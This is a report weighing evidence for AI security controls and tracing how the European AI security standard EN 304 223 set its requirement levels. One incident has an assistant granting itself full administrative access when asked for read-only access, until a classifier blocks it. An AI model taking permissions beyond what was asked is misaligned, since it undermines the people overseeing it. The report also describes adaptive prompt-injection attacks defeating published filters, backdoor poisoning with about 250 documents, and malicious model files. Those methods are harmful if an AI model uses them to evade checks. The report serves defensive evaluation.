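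The deepest difference between testing a security control and testing a medical treatment is that an adaptive attacker studies the control and deliberately looks for weaknesses. Evidence for an antibiotic can also go out of date, but bacteria evolve resistance through mutation and selection. Even a large, flawless trial could therefore give a filter a high rating that was accurate for that year's attacks and wrong by the next year. A control that removes the target, such as closing an unused port, is less exposed to this problem than one that has to recognise an attack.

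Attackers can also switch to unprotected targets. If half the companies in a trial install a control and criminals turn to the other half, the control will look very effective, even though the total number of attacks may not have changed. Some of the apparent benefit will disappear once everyone installs it. Vaccines, by contrast, often protect unvaccinated people too, because people who can't catch a disease don't pass it on. A certainty rating for a security control therefore needs a date and a description of the attackers, including whether they knew about the control and had a reason to beat it.

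## What is known about controls specific to AI

Researchers have tested prompt-injection filters far more than any other candidate control for the email assistant. The filters did badly against skilled attackers, although the models have since become much more resistant to prompt injection. The case for limiting permissions or checking hashes rests mainly on reasoning about how those controls work. The best evidence on human approval is one large experiment by a company that was about to reduce the number of approval prompts in its own product.

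### Filters and training against prompt injection

Developers can change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text, or train the model on examples of attacks. They can also add a filter, usually a smaller model that classifies incoming text as safe or suspicious. A few defences run a hidden check, such as giving a model a dummy task to see whether the incoming text stops the model from completing it.

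*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences of these kinds. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed collections of known attacks or generic attack programs. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks. They wrote programs that revise each attack based on its result, and ran them with plenty of computing power. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

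| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| Filters | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden checks | 2 | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user, rather than an outsider, tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The other ten address prompt injection. One of these, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to resist injected instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, 2% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones.

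On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against a person.

These attackers had advantages that an outsider writing to a company may lack. For example, the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score. A criminal could get the same feedback only by obtaining a copy of the filter to practise on. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately ignored the resources an attack required, and they used different benchmarks for different defences, so their percentages can't be used to rank the twelve. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

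The study is strong evidence that none of these defences can be relied on against a determined attacker. It doesn't measure how many ordinary fraudulent emails a filter would stop. If a filter wrongly held back 1% of legitimate mail, an employee would have to check 100 of every 10,000 genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues note that many of the successful attacks looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to catch them would hold back more genuine mail.

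David C was similarly cautious in his December 2025 assessment for the National Cyber Security Centre. He advised against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and warned buyers to beware of any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection. He did see value in making attacks harder, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and a company that logs failed tool calls may notice the early ones. He wrote that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

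### Injection rates on 2026 models

Developers have since made their models much more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The firm selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions that had worked on several models. It ran them in 37 scenarios where a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

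People developed these fixed attacks against other models. Anthropic leaves out the models that competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that the 1.0% does not show what would happen if someone spent a month developing attacks against Fable 5.1.

The choice of attacks affects the measured success rate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September card gave 4.8% for the same model, with results that covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Gray Swan had also begun testing with some of Anthropic's general safeguards switched on, so the new attacks may not account for the whole change.

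Attackers' success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. Within 15 attempts, attackers never succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it used tools, but they succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of first attempts succeeded in a screen-based system. By the 200th attempt, the success rate in the screen-based system was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. An email assistant that calls mail and payment tools is closer to the safer case than one that clicks through a bank's website.

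Anthropic has published better evidence on safeguards, from a test in which an adaptive program made 100 attempts in each of a range of browser environments. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards therefore made almost no difference for this model, while the improved ones blocked more than four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded. But the attacker was Anthropic's own program, and Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers succeed where automated ones fail.

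OpenAI reports separate figures for direct injection attacks, which come from the user, and indirect ones, which are hidden in material such as a web page or an email. In August 2026, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The email assistant faces indirect attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that later model as more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

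Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an independent firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tested agents from both companies in 72 scenarios, running each ten times. Claude Code is a programming agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action before the agent carries it out, and other software screens incoming text. None of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate without these safeguards was only 0.09%, so the test could hardly show whether auto mode added any protection.

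A reviewing layer had a clearer effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before the results came out, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would provide, because the attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios. Even if all 72 are safe, up to 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model rather than the models tested.

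There is reason to think the progress reflects more than training against the attacks used in the tests. According to Nasr and colleagues, research on image classifiers found that training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but training with a program that kept generating new ones produced real robustness. OpenAI now has such a program, GPT-Red, which learns to attack by playing against defenders. It is still unclear whether models hardened in this way also resist attacks unlike those the program generates. Only skilled people attacking the current models with full knowledge of their defences could settle that.

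Buyers can't easily compare the published figures. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none. A newer model isn't always more resistant to injection. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticised Anthropic for reporting a decline in Mythos 5's resistance "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

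Even a 0.1% success rate matters when, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Minimal permissions protect a company even when an attacker has manipulated the model. No trial is needed to show that a list of approved accounts works against text hidden in an email, because the payment system never processes the email. Payment limits also cap the damage. If the assistant can make ten payments a day of up to £500 each, an attacker who controls it completely can misdirect at most £5,000 a day, and only to suppliers the company already knows.

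Whether companies keep permissions tight is much less certain. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically any command, and the share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A sandbox provides stricter isolation by cutting the agent's tools off from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

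An agent that can assign permissions can also loosen them. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The auto mode classifier blocked the action. No attacker was involved, so minimal permissions also help against ordinary mistakes.

A fixed limit has an obvious drawback: an assistant that can pay only approved accounts can't pay a new supplier. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to give agents more freedom by keeping track of where each piece of information came from. It uses two language models and an ordinary program, called an interpreter, and works in four steps:

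1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. The second model reads outside text, such as an invoice, and extracts what the plan needs. It has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter carries out the plan and attaches labels to every value, recording its source and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

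The first two steps stop an outsider from changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending the design, explains that the outsider can still change the data. When the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, for instance, the hidden line can't add a second payment, but it might still supply a false account number. Because the labels record that the number came from a stranger's email, a suitable policy denies the payment unless the number is already on the approved list.

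Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The CaMeL agent also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo.

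The guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not the truth of what it writes, so a malicious email could still make the assistant's summary of it misleading, and an employee might act on that summary. CaMeL also can't easily handle a request such as "do what the client asks in this email", because the first model has to write the plan before the email is read. AgentDojo has only 97 tasks, so an office with many open-ended requests could lose far more than one task in twelve.

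Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that allows payments to any account gives no protection. Nasr and colleagues didn't include CaMeL among the twelve defences they attacked, and five of CaMeL's designers were co-authors of that study. The case that CaMeL resists adaptive attacks therefore rests mostly on argument rather than tests, though the argument is good. Rewording the email doesn't help an attacker, who has to find a mistake in the interpreter or a gap in the policies.

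David C likewise recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code whose behaviour doesn't depend on a language model, over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

### Screening and recording training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. On that assumption, larger models would be safer because they learn from more data. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, on training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

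Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models of every size tested a backdoor, a behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish. If the attack had required a constant percentage of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the smallest training set would have needed about 10,800 in the largest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

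The experiments leave several questions open. The largest model was small by 2026 standards, and gibberish is a simpler behaviour to plant than approving invoices from one particular supplier. The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's selection process, if there is one. Later training might also weaken a backdoor. But the study shows that the size of a training set is no protection by itself.

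It also makes screening look difficult. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set had about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Automatic filters can check every document, and wrongly discarding a good document does less harm here than wrongly discarding an email from a company's inbox. A filter that wrongly discarded 0.1% of good documents would remove 260,000, which would make little difference to a developer. Some poisoned documents would still get through, though. If a filter catches 90% of them, the attacker has to plant 2,500 instead of 250, and if it catches 99%, 25,000. That is harder, but an attacker who can generate text automatically may still manage it. The catch rate would probably also fall once attackers knew how the filter worked.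 Nasr and colleagues list poisoning and backdoors among the areas where stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

If screening is unreliable, records of data sources become more valuable. Without them, a developer who learns that a website has been serving poisoned pages has to treat every model as suspect. But records don't repair a poisoned model, which may need retraining.

A list of web addresses isn't a sufficient record, because the content at an address can change. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two widely used collections distributed as lists of addresses. The same share of 260 million text documents would be 26,000, about a hundred times the number that Souly and colleagues needed. If the list includes a hash of each item,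 a developer can detect later changes to the items. This follows from how hashes work, but there is no comparable evidence on how often records have helped a developer find a poisoned model, or how much time they saved.

### Integrity of model files

The evidence for hashes is mathematical, but a hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the user finds it. In February 2016 an attacker broke into the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, and directed visitors to an altered version. The attacker told the news site ZDNet that he had also replaced the published hash, so anyone who checked the altered version against it would have found a match.

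A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who takes over the website can replace the file but can't sign the new one without the secret key. The user still needs to get the public key from a source the attacker doesn't control.

A signature identifies who released a file but doesn't establish that the file is safe. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into a SolarWinds software update before the company signed it, and about 18,000 customers received the update with a valid signature. A signature can't reveal poisoned training data either.

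File formats address a different danger, that opening a model will run hidden code. Many developers have saved models with pickle, a standard Python method, although Python's documentation warns that loading an untrusted pickle file can run any code it contains. Attackers have exploited this. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

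Hugging Face developed safetensors, an alternative to pickle that stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. The format has no place for a program, so loading a file shouldn't run one. A 2023 audit of the code by the security firm Trail of Bits found no serious flaw that would let an attacker run a program this way. The software that reads a file can still contain bugs. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted mode for loading pickle files that was supposed to block hidden code. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that an attacker could get around the restriction in older versions.

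A safe format also can't show what the weights do. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered an open model to give a false answer about the first person to walk on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's. A safe format would have made no difference because the change was in the weights, and a signature would have helped only users who checked who had signed the model.

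These incidents show that tampering happens and that each control blocks a specific form of it, but not how common tampering is or how many users would check a hash if one were available.

### Human approval

The data on human approval come mostly from programming agents, which ask for permission far more often than an email assistant would. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approved 97% of its requests. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a study, telling them only that it was about coding. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command.

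Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue, which Ou had warned about, therefore lowered the refusal rate, but most testers missed the danger even when fresh.

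Adding a person to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The experiment didn't test whether people would help more if they saw only the few requests for which the classifier's confidence was low.

Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would not hurt them, and people may be more careful with their own code. But the dangerous commands were not disguised. An attacker would try to make them look routine, and people might then catch even fewer.

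Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those using manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and a language model graded the harm.

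Claude Code users rejected 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans because they were poor, not dangerous, but they seem to have read them. Someone who approves three payments a day to new suppliers could likewise be more attentive than a programmer who approves hundreds of commands. It would help if the approval screen showed that the account number was new and came from an email. None of these studies tested payments, so the 13.6% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for the email assistant.

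### How the evidence compares

The certainty ratings in the table below use GRADE's four terms, and each applies only to the effect in its row. None of this research compared losses at companies with and without a control, so certainty about any control's effect on losses is very low. The table leaves out staff training, for which the best evidence is the San Diego phishing trial.

| Control | Kind of evidence | Effect size | Survives adaptive attack? | Certainty |
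|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published injection defences, including filters | Attack tests | Near-zero attack success on fixed tests for most; above 90% under adaptive attack for most | No | High that strong attackers get through; very low on how much ordinary fraud they stop |
| Resistance built into 2026 models, with developers' safeguards | Developers' and commissioned attack tests | From no successes to a few per cent in recent tests of the leading models | Partly; few tests used attacks tailored to the current model | Moderate that models have improved; low on skilled attackers who practise on them |
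| Minimal permissions | Mechanism | Caps the loss at what the permissions allow | Yes, if the limit is outside the model's control | High where the company sets the limit correctly; low on whether companies keep it |
| Separating instructions from data (CaMeL) | Mechanism and a benchmark | Nearly all attacks blocked; tasks completed fall from 84% to 77% | Probably, unless the policies or the interpreter have flaws | Moderate |
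| Screening of training data | Poisoning experiments, which measure the threat and not the control | Unknown; about 250 missed documents can be enough | Doubtful | Very low |
| Records of data sources | Mechanism | Makes affected models traceable; time saved unknown | Doesn't block attacks; hashes reveal later changes to the data | High that records allow tracing; very low on how much they help in practice |
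| Hashes and signatures | Mathematics and incidents | Detect practically any change to a file after its release | Yes, if the user has a genuine hash or key | High |
| File formats that can't run code | Mechanism, an audit and incidents | Remove one way of running hidden code | Yes, apart from bugs in the loading software | High |
| Human approval | One large experiment and usage data | 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands caught | Not tested; disguised requests are probably harder to catch | Moderate for programming agents; low for payments |

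## How requirement levels were set in the European AI security standard

ETSI based EN 304 223 on the British code of practice and kept all of the code's requirement levels. DSIT chose those levels between May 2024 and January 2025, when there was even less evidence about AI-specific controls than there is now.

### From draft code to European Standard

In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. DSIT based a draft code on them and published it in a call for views that ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The call received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides, counts five responses from governments, ten from industry or trade associations and nine from membership bodies. The consultation also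 included 12 workshops.

DSIT published the final code on 31 January 2025 with the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), which goes through the changes principle by principle. The UK government took the code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

ETSI issued the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Its approval procedure for European Standards ran from 8 September to 8 December, and ETSI published the text as EN 304 223 in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. According to the NCSC, one reason for the upgrade was to align with the EU's AI Act.

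None of this changed a requirement level. The January code and the European Standard have the same 72 provisions at the same levels. ETSI did correct a few verbs. For example, DSIT had written that Developers "may" show others their log of changes to system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), and ETSI changed this to "can". DSIT had defined "may" to mean that something is possible, which is what ETSI means by "can".

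### Counting the levels

The count below treats each numbered provision in ETSI's text as one item. A provision with a "shall" anywhere in it counts as a requirement, and one with only "should" counts as a recommendation. This gives 49 requirements, 23 recommendations and no permissions. Four of the 49 requirements also contain a recommendation. Provision 5.1.3-1, for instance, requires companies to analyse threats but only recommends that they review the analysis regularly. Counting sentences instead of provisions would give different totals.

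Counted the same way, the draft code of May 2024 had 73 provisions: 43 requirements (59%), 29 recommendations and one "could". The share of requirements later rose to 68%.

| Principle | Draft: SHALL | Draft: SHOULD | Final: SHALL | Final: SHOULD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness of threats | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Secure design | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 3. Threats and risk management | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
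| 4. Human responsibility | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Protecting assets | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Supply chain | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Documentation | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Testing and evaluation | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10. Communication with users | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 11. Updates | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitoring | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 13. Disposal | – | – | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 29 | 49 | 23 |

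The draft's only "could" was in Principle 1. Principle 13 was new in the final code, and DSIT also moved some provisions between principles, so the rows don't compare identical material.

Principles 4, 9 and 12 contain 11 of the 23 recommendations. These principles cover human oversight, testing and monitoring, where someone has to judge how a model behaves. Requirements are more common where a company has to document something, inform someone or put an arrangement in place. Exceptions include the requirement to re-run evaluations on released models.

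### What changed, and the reasons given

The government recorded five changes of level. Comparing the draft with the final code shows at least four more that it didn't describe as changes of level.

| Subject | Draft | Final | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes for model components | SHOULD | SHALL | Feedback |
| Restoring a known good state | SHALL | SHOULD | Feedback |
| Applying controls to identified risks | SHOULD | SHALL | Feedback |
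| Guidance for users | SHOULD | SHALL | Feedback |
| Telling users about limitations and failure modes | SHOULD | SHALL | Feedback |
| Logging | SHOULD | SHALL | None for the level |
| Keeping staff aware of new threats | SHOULD | SHALL | None for the level |
| Safeguards on outputs, later human oversight | SHALL | SHOULD | None for the level |
| Checking that the Data Custodian's controls are in place | SHALL | SHOULD | None for the level |

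(A Data Custodian controls the data that an AI system uses and sets the policies for it.)

The term "feedback" gives little information about why respondents wanted a change or how many did. Forty-six respondents commented on the documentation principle, which covers hashes. The government called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of respondents raised it, so as few as seven comments could have put a provision in that category. Some of those comments may have come from trade associations that represent many companies.

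The provision on hashes changed in substance as well as level. The draft recommended that Developers include "cryptographic hashes or signatures" in their documentation. DSIT's final code requires them to release hashes to whoever receives the components. This is more useful, but the code no longer mentions signatures, which give better protection.

The draft required System Operators to be able to restore a compromised system to a known good state, but the final code only recommends it. This may be because a company renting a model over the internet can't restore an earlier version unless the supplier keeps one. A separate provision requires companies to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, which reduces the effect of the change.

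The government wrote in its account that draft provision 3.5 had become 3.4 and risen from "should" to "shall", but 3.4 is a "should" in the code, as is its counterpart in EN 304 223, provision 5.1.3-4. Draft 3.5, which recommended that System Operators apply controls to the risks they had identified, did become a "shall", but as provision 3.1.3. The final 3.4, on continuous monitoring, comes from draft 3.6, which was already a "should". The government evidently swapped the two new numbers. It also misnumbered the provisions on training data, so it may have been working from an earlier version of the code.

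The promoted provision is weaker than "shall" suggests. It requires System Operators to apply controls based on a range of considerations, including cost, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance for risk can apply very few.

DSIT also removed details that respondents found too prescriptive. The draft required companies to review their AI security training material at least every six months, whereas the final code requires them to do so "regularly". This gives companies more freedom, but assessors can't check compliance just by comparing the dates of two reviews, as they could have with the six-month limit.

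The draft recommended red teaming, in which skilled people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some respondents objected that the testing provisions were too detailed and that red teaming had no agreed international framework. DSIT cut the provisions back, and the term "red teaming" no longer appears in any of them. The final code recommends independent security testers without specifying how they should test.

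That was a reasonable response to the lack of an agreed method, but DSIT didn't apply the same reasoning when, in the same revision, it added the requirement that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, using wording that "a few stakeholders" had suggested. An assessor would need an agreed way of attacking a system to check that requirement too.

### The changes nobody announced

The final code turned the logging provision from a recommendation into a requirement and changed what companies have to record. The government said it had "slightly amended" the provision because the words "inputs and outputs" had confused people. The draft recommended logging everything that goes into and comes out of an AI system, but the final code requires a log of "system and user actions". Such a log would record that the email assistant paid a forged invoice, but might not include the hidden line that caused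 the payment.

The provision on keeping staff aware of new threats became stricter and broader. The draft recommended that organisations developing AI send their staff regular updates. The final version requires every organisation within the code's scope to ensure all its staff stay aware of the latest AI-related threats.

The change to human oversight may be the most consequential. The draft required "effective safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes", and mentioned trained human oversight as one possibility. The UK government rewrote the principle because some respondents had misunderstood it and others thought it too burdensome. The new provision recommends that Developers and System Operators build in the capability for human oversight. No provision now explicitly requires safeguards outside the model.

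Independent checks on what an AI assistant does, such as a payment system that rejects unapproved accounts, have better support as safeguards against prompt injection than most of the alternatives. The standard requires minimal permissions, which provide some of the same protection. But a company could meet this requirement by granting an assistant only the permissions it needs, including the power to pay new suppliers, and still have no independent check on how the assistant uses them.

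### What the government's evidence covered

DSIT commissioned four studies before it published the draft, two of which covered the problem rather than the remedies. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* describes vulnerabilities across the life of an AI system and how attackers could exploit them. It includes 22 examples of attacks, only a few of which had happened outside a demonstration. The other study surveyed 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, and found that 47% had no security practices specific to AI.

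These findings support the case for giving companies advice. They don't help a drafter decide whether a particular measure should be a SHALL.

The other two studies did examine remedies. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) collected 45 recommendations from 67 publications. Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University who also runs the AI security company Mindgard, found little evidence of how well the technical measures worked in practice. He identified 23 reported incidents or demonstrations against AI systems in use, fewer than 30% of which were actual security incidents. Only two of the reported cases included an examination of whether a defence worked on a live system.

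He also found that the main security frameworks overlapped heavily and sometimes cited one another. Ten of his sources recommend monitoring how people use a model and six recommend training staff, but these recommendations aren't necessarily independent. He cites only one source for using hashes to check that model files haven't changed, yet the case for hashes is much stronger than the case for training because it rests on mathematics. Counting endorsements would therefore have been a poor way to set requirement levels.

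The fourth and largest study, *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, analysed 415 documents, including 323 academic papers and 41 documents from standards bodies. It found no evaluation of a defence "in the wild", meaning in ordinary use. Many of the academic papers made unrealistic assumptions about attackers, such as complete knowledge of the model. The standards bodies' documents relied on qualitative analysis instead of experiments.

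Martinez del Rincon and colleagues predicted that most existing defences would underperform once millions of people used the systems they protected. They recommended that researchers test the proposed frameworks empirically. DSIT, which had paid for the study, therefore had a warning that nobody knew how well many of these measures worked. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* describes another review for DSIT, which drew on more than 9,100 sources and identified five areas that needed more research, including data integrity.

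### How much the evidence affected the levels

Evidence about threats influenced which subjects the code covers. Nothing in the published documents suggests that evidence about the effectiveness of controls influenced the requirement levels. The government attributed its changes to feedback, clarity, burden, repetition and the need to keep up with technology, and didn't attribute any of them to a finding that a control works or doesn't work.

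DSIT used criteria including "likely effectiveness and measurability" to compare a voluntary code with other policy options, such as regulation or a certification scheme. It did not use them to compare one provision with another.

For each principle, respondents to the consultation were asked whether they supported including it, and were invited to suggest changes to the wording or explain their opposition. Support ranged from 83% to 90%, but a respondent could support a principle on staff awareness and still think half of its provisions should be optional. None of these questions was about evidence that a provision would reduce attacks.

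There was little information about costs either. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question on financial implications, 62% expected some, but very few supplied figures. DSIT replied that it believed good security costs less than a successful attack. That may be true of security in general, but it doesn't show that each of the 49 requirements is worth its cost.

Complaints about burden explain some of the pattern. Respondents called the principles on human responsibility, supply chain, documentation and monitoring too burdensome. Recommendations now outnumber requirements in the principles on human responsibility and monitoring. But all six supply-chain provisions are requirements, so complaints didn't reliably lead to a lower level.

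### Four provisions compared

| Provision | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI security content in staff training (5.1.1-1) | SHALL | Indirect and discouraging: the San Diego phishing training reduced clicks by 1.7 percentage points |
| Logging (5.4.2-1) | SHALL | Mechanism: investigators need a record of what happened; size of benefit unknown |
| Analysing the logs (5.4.2-2) | SHOULD | Mechanism: a company can notice an attack only if a person or program examines the logs; detection rate unknown |
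| Capability for human oversight (5.1.4-1) | SHOULD | Discouraging for programming agents: testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands |

Strength of evidence can't explain the requirement levels. The evidence for training and for human oversight is similarly weak, but only training is mandatory. Logging and log analysis both have a plausible mechanism, but only one of them is mandatory.

The drafters can't fairly be blamed for all of this, because the San Diego results appeared in 2025 and the experiment on dangerous commands in 2026, after DSIT had settled the levels. Phishing training is also only a rough guide to AI security training. A programmer who has never heard of prompt injection can't design a system to limit it, so teaching developers about the attack may be worthwhile even if lessons on suspicious emails achieve little. That argument is much weaker for the requirement that all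 staff keep up with the latest AI threats.

The levels correspond better to how easily an assessor can check each requirement. Inspecting a training programme or a log file takes minutes, but judging whether someone has analysed the logs competently takes more time and skill. DSIT never gave a reason for the levels, so this may not have been why it chose them.

### The case for the drafters' choices

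There is a good practical reason to make logging mandatory and log analysis optional. An investigator can study logs after an attack even if the company never did, but nobody can recreate logs the company didn't keep. Requiring only logging preserves the evidence at a modest cost, although it gives up the chance to stop an attack in progress.

A similar argument supports the requirement level for human oversight. The standard covers fraud detectors that assess thousands of transactions an hour as well as assistants that pay a few invoices a day. Requiring human oversight of every system would be impractical for some and might achieve nothing in others. Instead, provision 5.1.4-3 requires technical measures to support human oversight wherever a company relies on it to control a risk. For example, a company that claims its employees will catch bad payments has to give them the technical means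 to do so.

The drafters' main defence is that a baseline has to suit small firms. Each extra SHALL may prevent a firm that meets all the others from claiming conformance. Continuous log analysis needs skilled people or paid services, and some respondents warned of a skills shortage. A ten-person company may reasonably keep its logs and call in an expert when something goes wrong. DSIT commissioned an implementation guide with small and medium-sized firms in mind, and many requirements leave room for judgement, with phrases such as "proportionate protections". The NCSC wanted the AI industry to support the standard because its requirements were reasonable and proportionate.

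This defence would be stronger if the baseline were smaller. It has 49 requirements, whereas the British law on consumer devices began with three. Twelve of the 49 fall solely on Developers or Data Custodians, but the other 37 can apply at least partly to System Operators, including a small company that only installs an email assistant. Some of these are conditional, such as the rules for poorly documented models, but the company still has to provide training tailored to each role, an inventory of assets, a vulnerability disclosure policy and a tested recovery plan.

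Concern for small firms also can't explain why DSIT made staff awareness mandatory, since that takes up every employee's time. Nor does it explain why DSIT dropped the explicit requirement for non-AI safeguards, because a safeguard such as a payment limit may cost a small company almost nothing.

The government gave a specific reason for a level only once. It wrote that Developers "should", rather than "shall", share their design documentation with System Operators and Data Custodians because some might find this complicated. If it had explained each of its other recommendations this way, companies would have known which ones were optional to spare small firms and which were optional because it doubted the control.

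## Whether a requirement may become mandatory before it is proved to work

DSIT set its requirement levels with hardly any evidence of how well the measures worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The report describes the dilemma but doesn't recommend how to resolve it.

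A standards committee needs evidence that an attack is a real danger and separate evidence that the control reduces it. Most of the public argument about AI is over evidence of danger, but a committee choosing between SHALL and SHOULD often has more trouble with evidence about the control. For example, prompt injection certainly happens, but that doesn't show that a filter does much to reduce it.

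### The case for waiting

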